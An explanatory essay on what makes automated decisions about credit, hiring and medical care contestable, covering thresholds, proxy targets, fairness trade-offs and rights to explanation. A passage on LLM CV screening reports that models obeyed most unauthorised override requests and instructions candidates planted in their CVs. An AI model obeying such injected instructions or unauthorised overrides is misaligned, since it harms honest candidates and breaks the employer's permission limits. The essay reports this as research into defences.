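# Ethical values in automated access decisions and what makes them contestable

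## What automated access decisions are and what can be contested in them

An access decision grants, refuses or limits a person's access to something important, such as credit, work, housing, benefits, education or medical care. Many organisations now make these decisions wholly or partly with automated systems. The organisation that uses a system is called its deployer, and is often not the developer that built it. The person the decision is about is called the decision subject.

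A typical system starts from data about the person, such as income, debts, payment history or a CV. A model turns the data into a score, which usually estimates something measurable (the target variable) that stands in for what the deployer cares about. A bank that wants reliable customers, for example, might train its model to predict whether a borrower will repay within two years. People at the bank choose a threshold, and the system answers yes to scores above it and no to scores below. Often a member of staff also checks the file, confirms the outcome, or makes the decision with the score in view.

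Suppose Marta asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model gives her a 72% chance of repaying. The bank lends only at 80% and above, so it refuses her even though, by its own estimate, she would probably repay. If the model's percentages are accurate, about 72 of every 100 applicants refused with her score would have repaid.

### Where these systems are in use

Lending is well documented. The European Banking Authority reported in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks used AI of some kind, and listed credit scoring among the uses. The European Central Bank held workshops with 13 banks in the summer of 2025. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten of them used AI for credit scoring, mostly with models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of splits. According to the ECB's *AI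 workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a person generally makes the decision with the model's support, but banks often fully automate decisions on small retail loans, and at some banks the "human in the loop" only explains the decision to customers who ask. The workshop findings come from a small sample and rely on the banks' own descriptions of their practices.

None of those banks used generative AI to score borrowers, but it has entered lending at an earlier stage. Since January 2026, TD Bank has used an AI agent to read mortgage borrowers' documents, calculate their income, run policy checks, flag discrepancies and write a summary. This stage now takes under three minutes, down from about 15 hours, according to PYMNTS's *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist*. American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* reports that a human credit adjudicator still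 decides. But the adjudicator now starts from the agent's summary, and could take a wrong income figure in it as fact.

In hiring it is harder to say where the decision happens. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their tools only supported decisions. In practice the tools were making decisions with no meaningful human involvement, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The ICO itself is slightly more cautious, saying that many employers are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is not based on an audit or investigation, so its findings can't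 be used to estimate a national rate. Automation in recruitment does seem likely to grow, though. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) cites a survey in which 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

A legal challenge can target the developer of a system as well as the organization that deploys it. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday, whose software screens applicants for other companies, must face claims in California that its AI tools unlawfully screened people out. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, reported that the plaintiff alleges the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him.

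Some employers now have large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, read job applicants' CVs. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built such a screening system and tested it with four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. The employer describes in ordinary language the job requirements and the rules for who advances, and the model returns a shortlist recommendation, a score, a set of ratings or a ranking. Numerical scores generally tracked real differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did, and when a model compared two CVs, the order in which they appeared changed which one it picked. Even where a recruiter makes the final decision, the screening can affect which applications the recruiter looks at and how they see the candidates.

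### Five things Marta could dispute

Marta could say that the bank has her facts wrong. Suppose its file still shows a car loan that she paid off in the spring. Her debts then look too large for her income, and her score comes out too low. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar mortgage refusal, where the wrong debt-to-income ratio might come from a clerical slip, stale records or a faulty formula. They argue that the easy remedy is for the bank to check its record with the applicant and rerun the application if the record is wrong.

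The prediction could be wrong for Marta even if her data is correct. Say she missed several payments during a long stay in hospital. The model has learned that missed payments tend to come before default, which is true of most people, but in her case the cause has gone away. This is hard to argue because she has to concede that the model works well in general. If a model is right 95% of the time, as in one of Huang and Grote's examples, the person must give some reason to think that she belongs to the other 5%, and finding that reason can take medical, financial or statistical knowledge that most applicants lack. Marta's score is also a probability, so even if she later repaid a loan in full, that would not show that 72% was wrong.

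She could also dispute how the bank applied its rule to her. Perhaps its policy sets a bar of 70% for applicants with a guarantor, and she has one, or perhaps it let the loan officer make an exception and the officer never opened the file. In hiring, Roy and colleagues distinguish recognising that a candidate meets a requirement, which is assessment, from waiving the requirement, which is an exercise of authority that an employer may reserve for an administrator. Language models can fail to observe this distinction. Without proper controls, they complied with about 65% of override requests from insiders who had no permission to make them, and with about 96% of the instructions that candidates had planted in their own CVs. Explicit permission rules and a clear separation between CV text and instructions could cut those figures to 1% and below 6%. When a model does comply, an honest candidate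 in the same pool might lose her place even if her own file and its assessment contain no errors.

Suppose the file is accurate, the prediction is as good as anyone could make it, and the bank followed its policy exactly. Marta can still ask why the bar is 80%. The bar is an encoded value, an ethical choice fixed in the system whether or not anyone stated it. By a simple calculation, a bank that sets the bar at 80% is treating the loss from one default as equal to the earnings from four repaid loans, and is giving no weight to the harm a refusal does to the applicant. A bar of 70% would let Marta in, along with other people who are more likely to default than the bank's current customers.

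Finally, she might object to the use of such a system at all. She may think that a bank should judge her on what she has done, not on what people with similar records tend to do, or that someone should hear her out before refusing her. Such objections sometimes succeed. In 2020, when the pandemic prevented British students from sitting their exams, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to determine their final grades. Students protested, critics raised concerns about socioeconomic discrimination and the lack of an appeal, and the authorities replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments, according to a University of Melbourne article.

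When Marta disputes her data, the prediction or the application of the rule, she is holding the bank to its own standards. The bank already wants true records, accurate forecasts and staff who follow its policy. If she is right, it has failed to meet those standards, and it can usually fix the mistake without changing anything for the next applicant. When she disputes the 80% or the use of the model, she is challenging the standards themselves. The bank can agree with every fact she states and still refuse her. She needs someone with the authority to set lending policy, because a clerk who can only correct her file can't help. If she wins, the answer changes for everyone in her position.

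The University of Melbourne article raises the question of what grounds a person has for contesting a decision when the algorithm has followed its programming. Appeals staff who only check files can truthfully report that they found no errors, but they can't answer that question.

The two kinds of dispute can overlap. If the model marked Marta down for being a woman, she would be challenging a design choice, and where the law forbids that choice, she would also be holding the bank to a standard that already binds it. A complaint about the prediction can also become one about values if she asks whether repayment within two years was the right thing to predict.

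### What people ask to be able to contest

A 2019 Australian government consultation on AI ethics principles provides some evidence of how far people want this ability to extend. One of the principles, contestability, required an efficient process for anyone affected by an algorithm to "challenge the use or output of the algorithm". *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses the 65 of 116 public submissions that mentioned contesting, appeals or redress.

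Many of the 65 submissions supported the wording but wanted the grounds for challenge to include the algorithm's design (its features, training data and decision rules), how an organisation deploys it, the role of any human decision-maker, and effects on groups, such as discrimination. Combined with the government's original wording, these grounds would cover a single wrong output, the rule behind it and the choice to use the system. Several submissions also doubted that individuals could manage the harder challenges alone, because many systems are complex and opaque. Some suggested class actions, or letting lawyers and other groups contest on a person's behalf. Victoria's information commissioner wanted to extend the right to people whom an algorithm might affect in future.

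The submissions were more conservative about procedure. Most envisaged challenges going through the complaints desks, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts that already deal with human decisions, and some insisted on a human reviewer. National Australia Bank was less supportive of human review, warning that a human who remakes a decision can introduce bias and inconsistency. Only Deakin University thought that challenging an algorithm's design might need new institutions.

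These were mostly universities and companies, with some community organisations, and Lyons and colleagues state that the group does not represent the public. The people most exposed to automated decisions are largely missing. So the study is good evidence of the range of things people might want to contest, but not of how many people want to contest each one.

### Contestability, recourse and justification

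Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision, or the standard behind it, and to have it changed if the challenge is good. Huang and Grote define it more narrowly, saying that a decision is contestable when the person it concerns receives information that gives her grounds to demand its revocation. They use "revocation" to include reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the procedure again. Contestability in this sense concerns a decision already made about one person. It is also adversarial, because the person starts from the belief that something went wrong and the organisation may have reasons to hide its errors.

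Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how good the information has to be. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard. A letter confirming that Marta's car loan is closed would meet it. If the bank then reran her application and the score came out at 83%, that would meet the overturn standard as well.

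Recourse is advice on what a person can change about herself to get a different decision next time. The bank might tell Marta to pay down her credit card and reapply in six months. This assumes cooperation, since both sides accept the refusal as sound. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) similarly distinguishes recourse, where the person sees the decision as correct, from contestability, where she sees it as incorrect. The two also require different information. Useful advice concerns things Marta can change, whereas evidence of wrongful treatment often concerns things she can't, such as her race or age. If the refusal was wrong, telling her to improve herself puts a burden on her that belongs to the bank.

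Justification concerns whether the model is reliable and whether its use is fair and legitimate for everyone it might be used to assess. Huang and Grote give this work to experts, who test, document and monitor the model, while the public receives assurance that they have done so. Developers and deployers bear the burden of proof in justifying the system, whereas the decision subject bears it in contesting a decision. Whether the system is justified and whether a particular decision is right are separate questions. The bank may have an excellent model and still have refused Marta because of a car loan that is no longer active.

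Huang and Grote have a sensible reason for keeping these apart, since the information needed to defend a model for a whole population differs from what one applicant needs to challenge one refusal. But their division makes Marta's question about the 80% a matter of justification, where her role is to be reassured. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) defines contestability broadly enough to include her question, because its definition covers influence over future decision-making as well as over immediate outcomes. This wider definition fits better with what the Australian submissions asked for. Huang and Grote also assume, for simplicity, that no human is involved. Where a loan officer has the final say, Marta would need to know what the officer did with the score, because a person can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one.

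There are three main reasons people should be able to contest automated decisions. The most practical is that systems make mistakes, and the people affected are often well placed to notice them. One of the Australian submissions warned that without challenges a failing system could go undetected for long periods, and Moreira and colleagues add that the pattern of complaints can show an organisation where its model has blind spots. The second is respect for the person. People should have some say in decisions that shape their lives, and Huang and Grote treat the ability to contest as central to human agency. The third is power. The bank knows how its model works and Marta does not, and a duty to answer her narrows that gap. European law recognises the claim in part. For decisions made solely by automated means, the General Data Protection Regulation requires safeguards that include human intervention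 and the right "to contest the decision". This is one reason it matters whether an employer's tool supports a decision or makes it.

People who agree that Marta should be able to challenge the bank disagree about what she needs for that. Some think the bank owes her reasons. Others think reasons are not enough, because they explain a decision without letting her check it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) separates the question "Why this decision?" from "Was it correct?" and argues that she needs evidence to answer the second. Others would give her a human reviewer with the information, competence and authority to change the outcome. Some look beyond the individual case to published rules, audits (systematic checks of a system's behaviour across many people) and challenges by groups. Others want the people a system governs to choose its values, and some would not automate certain access decisions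 at all.

Much of this disagreement depends on two questions of fact: whether people can use the routes they are given to challenge a decision, and whether a successful challenge changes the rule or only that person's result. Australia's "robo-debt" scheme gives reason to worry about both. Over four years, the government matched welfare payments against tax returns and sent out debt notices that pressed recipients to prove they owed nothing. Lyons and colleagues recount that some recipients took their notices to a tribunal and won, while many never contested them. The scheme continued despite these rulings, and the government did not concede that it was unlawful until after a class action.

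## How ethical choices are built into a decision system

The 80% bar is only one of the ethical choices in the system at Marta's bank. Others include what the model should predict and which rules override its score. Different people make these choices, often in different companies, and an applicant could find out about some of them much more easily than others.

### The target variable

A developer can't train a model to predict creditworthiness, merit or medical need directly, because no dataset contains them. Huang and Grote call such qualities latent constructs. The developer has to choose a measurable proxy, which may not match the construct. One of Huang and Grote's examples is grading individual students partly by their school's past results. Another is predicting reoffending from recent criminal history, which counts against people from heavily policed communities.

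One well-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines its use at one hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and the hospital referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. By industry estimates, health systems apply similar tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

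The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for a study of a commercial product, they could also see what the algorithm was trained to predict, which was each patient's total medical costs in the coming year.

The system predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, but blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern.

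The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the medical system and doctors' own biases. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted costs accurately was bound to understate how ill Black patients were. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but this didn't prevent the problem.

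To measure the effect on who qualified, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new models on the same data by the same method, changing only the target variable, and examined the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

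| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Someone has to choose which outcome the model should predict. Predictive accuracy can't settle the choice, because each model does best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Switching from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share of the top group, but that group then accounts for about a quarter less of the total cost, so whoever chooses has to weigh one effect against the other.

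Cost was an understandable choice because insurers record it well, the programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted it. But according to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not lower costs overall. Using any of the three targets also means assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra help, which none of the models tests.

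The developer usually picks the target, and the deployer buys the finished system. Staff who use the scores can't easily tell whether the target was a poor choice. Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments in this programme, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score band. The paper describes this as a small correction by the doctors, though the difference was not statistically significant in its own test. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that clinicians see one patient at a time and can't judge how a model performs across a population. Its example is a sepsis alarm that hundreds of US hospitals had installed before anyone evaluated it independently. The evaluation found that the alarm missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were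 false.

A patient would have had even less chance of noticing, because every entry in her record could have been correct. But if she had learned what the model predicted, she would have had a strong argument that it didn't fit the programme's stated purpose of finding people with complex health needs. A bad prediction target can conflict with the deployer's own aim, which makes it easier to argue against than a threshold once someone has found it.

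### What has changed since the 2019 study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes a wider fix as a goal for a future round of development.

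Researchers have since built tools to catch the problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested one method, AEquity, on the health-cost case. With a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, AEquity could identify which of the three candidate targets produced the least bias. A developer could run this check before building the full model, but it can only compare targets that someone has thought to record.

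Another approach is to deliberately change the model's target. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, adjusts its payments to health plans using predicted spending, so it can pay plans too little for groups that have received too little care in the past. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes two algorithms that target a "fair" level of spending for minority groups, and reports that they can do so without losing overall predictive performance, though someone still has to decide what level is fair.

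From January 2025, US rules required certified health-record software with a predictive tool to give its users 31 pieces of information about that tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, the data it learned from and how well it performed. In October 2026 the federal office for health IT, ONC, issued a rule abolishing the requirement. Healthcare Dive reported that officials had originally proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, arguing that many were already established practice, duplicated other rules or overburdened companies. The final rule removes only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still drops the transparency requirement. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*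 (2026), the rule generally takes effect 60 days after publication, in late December 2026, with some provisions following on January 1, 2027. The information went to the software's users, not to patients, so the main loss is that hospitals will find it harder to ask what a "risk score" really measures.

A separate federal rule from 2024 forbids health providers to discriminate through the decision tools they use in patient care. Providers had to comply by May 2025, although the American College of Radiology noted that changes at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had made enforcement uncertain. A court has since struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but HHS (2026) announced that the rule's "core protections" remain in effect. Providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age and similar traits as inputs. That search would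 have missed the algorithm in the 2019 study, which didn't use race, but the general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

### The threshold

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank G and a default costs it L. If an applicant's chance of repaying is p, lending to her earns pG on average and loses (1 − p)L. The loan is worth making when

pG > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L / (L + G).

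With L = 4 and G = 1, the bar is 4/5, or 0.80. Marta's chance of repaying is 0.72, so lending to her would on average earn 0.72 and lose 0.28 × 4 = 1.12, a net loss of 0.40. If only money counts, the bank is right to refuse her.

In this calculation, refusing someone costs nothing. Suppose the bank also counted a harm of weight w each time it refused a person who would have repaid. Refusing Marta would then have an average cost of pw, and the bank should lend whenever

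p > L / (L + G + w).

With w = 1, the approval threshold falls to 4/6, or 0.67, and Marta gets her loan. Her data and the prediction haven't changed, so only w is left to dispute. Marta is approved when w is above about 0.56, so anyone who thinks the harm of wrongly refusing a good payer is more than about 56% as large as the benefit of the bank's profit on a loan should want her approved.

The bank can reasonably reply that lending to 100 people like Marta would leave it 40 worse off, because 72 of them would earn it 72 and the other 28 would cost it 112. That money has to come from shareholders, other borrowers or the public. Default can also ruin the borrower. If the bank counts that harm too, with a weight of 2, the loss on a default becomes 6 and the bar becomes 6 / (6 + 1 + 1) = 0.75, so Marta is refused again. Two people who both care about applicants can therefore disagree about the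 bar. The bank might instead charge her more, which changes the ethical question from whether she gets a loan to what she pays for it. Raising G to 1.6 lowers the bank's purely financial bar to 0.71, so she would qualify, provided the higher payments don't make her more likely to default.

The same arithmetic gives very different thresholds elsewhere. If a school that uses software to detect cheating considers a false accusation 19 times as bad as letting a cheat go, it should accuse a student only when the probability of cheating is above 95%. When places are scarce, as in the hospital programme, the number of places determines the threshold. A cut-off at the 97th percentile means that somebody decided to pay for automatic entry for about 3% of patients.

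*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* uses the philosophical term "inductive risk" for the chance of error that a decision maker accepts, and treats setting that chance as an ethical decision. It also distinguishes two senses in which a decision can be correct. A decision is normatively correct if it matches the truth about the person, so refusing someone who would have repaid is normatively incorrect. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from the true probability and the chosen bar. At a bar of 80%, refusing Marta is epistemically correct even if she would have repaid every instalment. The paper accepts that people can challenge the bar on ethical grounds, but sets those challenges aside to focus on errors that the decision maker would recognise by its own norms. A bank could therefore answer every challenge of the kind the paper develops and still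 leave w at zero.

The deployer normally sets the threshold, through a credit committee or a manager responsible for the product, though a developer may supply a default value. Some researchers want the people affected to help choose the weights. Applicants rarely see the threshold. Someone with the bank's records could estimate it from the borrowers who were only just approved. If 80% of them repaid, the threshold is near 0.80. But this doesn't reveal the weights behind it. L = 8, G = 1 and w = 1 also give a threshold of 0.80, so a bank could say that it already counts the harm of refusal and loses more on each default. To check that, an outsider would also need the bank's loss figures.

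### Fairness constraints

A deployer may also want to limit how the system's decisions or errors differ between groups. Such a fairness constraint can take several mathematical forms. In lending, three common ones are:

- **Equal approval rates.** The same share of each group gets a loan. Researchers usually call this demographic parity.
- **Equal error rates.** The system refuses the same share of good payers in each group, and approves the same share of would-be defaulters. This is equalized odds. A weaker version, equal opportunity, looks only at the good payers.
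- **Equal predictive value.** Among the people who get loans, the same share repay in each group.

Problems arise with these seemingly fair practices when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who would repay. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 80% of group A would repay, compared with 60% of group B. Suppose also that the bank achieves equal predictive value, with 90% of approved applicants repaying in both groups, and refuses 20% of good payers in each.

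| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would repay, and approved | 640 | 480 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Would default, but approved | 71 | 53 |
| Share of would-be defaulters approved | 36% | 13% |
| Overall approval rate | 71% | 53% |

The figures for defaulters follow from those above. If 640 good payers make up 90% of group A's approvals, about 71 defaulters must make up the rest, and 71 out of 200 is 36%. The same calculation for group B gives 53 out of 400, or 13%. Someone who would default is therefore nearly three times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. This disparity can arise without anyone at the bank intending it, and no method of setting the approval threshold could avoid it while the other figures stay the same.

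Alexandra Chouldechova proved the general point in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). In the terms of the example, with base rate b, predictive value v and a share m of good payers refused, the share of would-be defaulters who get loans must be

b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m).

Suppose that approved applicants repay at the same rate in two groups, and that the bank rejects the same share of the applicants who would repay in each group. If the groups differ in the overall share of applicants who would repay, the bank must approve a different share of would-be defaulters in each group. The only exceptions are when no approved applicant defaults or when the bank approves nobody who would repay.

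Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), with no threshold involved. They asked for calibration, which means that of the people given a score of 70%, 70% really do repay, in each group. They also asked that good payers have the same average score in both groups, and that would-be defaulters do too. Call these two averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so bx + (1 − b)y = b, which rearranges to

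y / (1 − x) = b / (1 − b).

The right-hand side is 4 for group A and 1.5 for group B, so the same x and y can't satisfy both. For example, if good payers' scores average 0.85 in each group, defaulters' scores must average 0.60 in group A and about 0.23 in group B. Both averages can match across groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with every good payer scoring 1 and every defaulter 0. Even perfect prediction would leave approval rates at 80% and 60%, failing the test of equal approval rates.

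Much of this work responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk about twice as often as White ones. The developer answered that a given score corresponded to about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Both claims were accurate, but they relied on different fairness constraints. The tool could not have met both constraints because the groups had different rates of recorded reoffending.

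So a bank has to choose which inequality to accept. If it approves 13% of would-be defaulters and refuses 20% of good payers in both groups, 96% of its approved borrowers in group A will repay, compared with 90% in group B. Group B's loans are then riskier, and critics will say the bank has favoured that group. The bank may also need a different approval threshold for each group to achieve its chosen balance. Marta, at 72%, could then get a loan while someone from the other group, also at 72%, is refused. Many people would call that unfair, and discrimination law may forbid it.

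*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026)

 warns against applying any of these tests mechanically in medicine, because patient populations and the costs of errors differ from one setting to another. The choice of test also depends on the target variable, an example of which that paper takes from the health-cost study. The cost algorithm passed a calibration test when the outcome was spending and failed it when the outcome was illness. A bank whose target is flawed can satisfy a fairness constraint perfectly and still treat a group badly.

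Base rates are open to the same suspicion. Group B's 60% might reflect lower wages, or higher interest rates that made its loans harder to repay. The bank also sees repayment only among people it lent to, so its figures for everyone else are estimates. People who favour equal approval rates often do so because they don't want to treat the results of past disadvantage as a neutral fact about who deserves credit. Their opponents reply that a loan doesn't help someone who then defaults on it.

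Data scientists and compliance lawyers tend to settle these questions between them, guided by whatever legal tests apply, such as the four-fifths rule for selection rates in American employment. An individual can't tell which constraint they chose. Marta's refusal letter would look the same under any of them. To detect a constraint, someone needs the decisions on many people, along with their group membership and, for two of the three constraints, a record of who repaid.

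### Rules that override the score

Some choices are rules that override the prediction. A lender may refuse anyone who is under 18 or on a sanctions list, however good their score. A rule that forbids approval has the same effect as setting the threshold above any possible score for the people it covers, and a rule that requires approval has the same effect as setting it to zero.

Legislatures write some of these rules. US federal law requires managers of federally assisted housing to reject any household that includes someone who must register as a sex offender for life, even if there is evidence that the person is now safe. Texas law, by contrast, has guaranteed places at state universities since the late 1990s to students near the top of their high school class, whatever their test scores, with a tighter cut-off at the University of Texas at Austin. Because the Texas rule compares students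 with their own classmates, a strong student at a poor school doesn't have to outscore one from a rich school. The choice of comparison is a judgment about fairness, and anyone can read it in the statute and dispute it.

A drawback of rules is that they apply to some people their purpose doesn't cover and miss others it does. Rules can also conflict, so someone must decide which takes precedence when one requires approval and another forbids it. But a person can usually tell whether a rule applied to her, which is much harder with a score calculated from hundreds of inputs.

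That advantage depends on the rule being public. Deployers write many rules of their own, and these can affect decisions as much as the model does. Enrolment in the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether she lived in a nursing home and whether she had been continuously insured. The last condition could exclude people who lose their cover when they change jobs, however ill they are. An explanation of the score would not have told a high-scoring patient with a gap in her insurance why she was excluded.

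### Language models as screeners

An employer that uses a language model to read CVs may never choose a target variable or a threshold. It might instead write an instruction such as "shortlist strong candidates with relevant experience", without defining "strong". How the model interprets the word depends partly on its training, first on a vast amount of human writing and then on examples and ratings of good behaviour. It also depends on the developer's principles. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and under both, the model is generally meant to follow a deployer's instructions within limits set by the developer. The employer's own instructions come last, and they are the only one of these influences that the employer controls.

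Language models can favour some job candidates over others by gender and race without any employer asking for it. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang, Lin and Tai, 2025), five models scored about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower ones. At a given cut-off, these differences could shift a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

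Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made a hiring test more realistic by adding details such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between otherwise similar candidates. Where there was a gap, it favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones. The result for race is the opposite of An and colleagues' result for Black men, so an employer can't assume that a model's bias will run in the direction seen in somebody else's test.

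Telling a model not to discriminate had seemed to work in earlier, simpler tests, but Karvonen and Marks found that it failed once the tests included realistic details. The models could also infer race or gender from clues such as the college a candidate attended, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. Karvonen and Marks had more success finding and neutralising the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender, which kept the gaps below 2.5%. An employer that rents a commercial model can't do this, because it has no access to the model's internals.

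Some of the preferences have nothing to do with legally protected groups. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models tend to prefer CVs they wrote. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own CVs. Simple measures aimed at the model's ability to recognise its own writing cut this bias by more than half. Employers probably wouldn't defend this preference, but an ordinary fairness audit by race and sex wouldn't test for it.

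Instructions seem to work better on narrow, checkable matters. In experiments by Roy and colleagues, explicit permission rules nearly eliminated unauthorised overrides. "Only an administrator may waive the degree requirement" has a clear test, whereas "Be fair to all candidates" leaves the model to decide what fairness requires. The earlier problem of choosing between constraints then returns, and no person has made the choice. The 2025 results come from older models, and newer ones may behave differently, so an employer would have to repeat the tests on the model it uses.

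An employer could partly remedy this by giving the model less to decide. The model could extract facts from each CV, such as years of experience and qualifications, while ordinary software applies the employer's written rules and threshold. Extraction still involves judgment, since somebody has to decide what counts as relevant experience. But the threshold would again be a number that a person chose and could be asked to defend.

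A rejected candidate usually sees neither the employer's instructions to the model nor the model's name. An outsider who knows which model it is can send it pairs of CVs that differ only in the candidate's name and compare the results. But without the employer's instructions, this test may be a poor guide to how the real system behaves. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, adding a few details about the company produced a bias that had not appeared in the simpler test.

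## The view that people are owed reasons

Marta knows the bank refused her, but she doesn't know that its bar is 80%, let alone why. Many philosophers and lawyers think the bank owes her an explanation. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives one of the most developed arguments for this view.

### Why the bank might owe Marta an explanation

Vredenburgh begins with the abilities people need to look after their interests in an institution that has power over them. They need to be able to plan, which requires knowing what would qualify them for a loan or a job. They also need to be able to hold decision makers to account for mistakes and unfairness, and to put their interests and values to the people who write the rules. She calls these abilities informed self-advocacy.

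In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that scored teachers' performance, and used the scores in deciding whom to fire. An outside company had built the model, which was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. They couldn't tell how to score better, whether a score contained a mistake, or whether it measured good teaching.

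Vredenburgh uses T. M. Scanlon's theory of rights, which says that a right must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, must do so better than the alternatives, and must impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She thinks informed self-advocacy is important enough to ground a right because few people can opt out of the institutions that provide credit, work and public services. She argues that such institutions are legitimate only if people can follow their rules and correct their mistakes. Punishing someone under a secret law seems wrong for the same reason, even if the law is sensible.

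People may need reasons to recognise evidence of wrongdoing, which is a response to the objection that they need the evidence more. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for all of them, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test in the applications. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Behm did not need an explanation to complain, but Vredenburgh doubts that most people in his position would have realised that the score was worth complaining about. Similarly, an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not realise that the employer was using it as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful proxy. She cannot see what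 is wrong with the decision unless she knows why the employer thought the score mattered.

Vredenburgh therefore thinks people should get two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation covers what people in general need to do to get the result they want, such as which habits tend to lead to repayment and which of those habits the bank rewards. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it. For Marta, this could be as short as "We lend at 80% and above because one default costs us as much as we earn on four repaid loans."

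This reason doesn't have to persuade Marta. Vredenburgh asks for less than political philosophers who think institutions must offer reasons that every citizen should find reasonable. She thinks a private bank should take Marta's interests into account, but not that it should give her an equal say in its policy. Once Marta has the bank's reason, she can argue with it. She could ask for the loss figures, or ask why the bank gives no weight to the harm of refusing a good payer.

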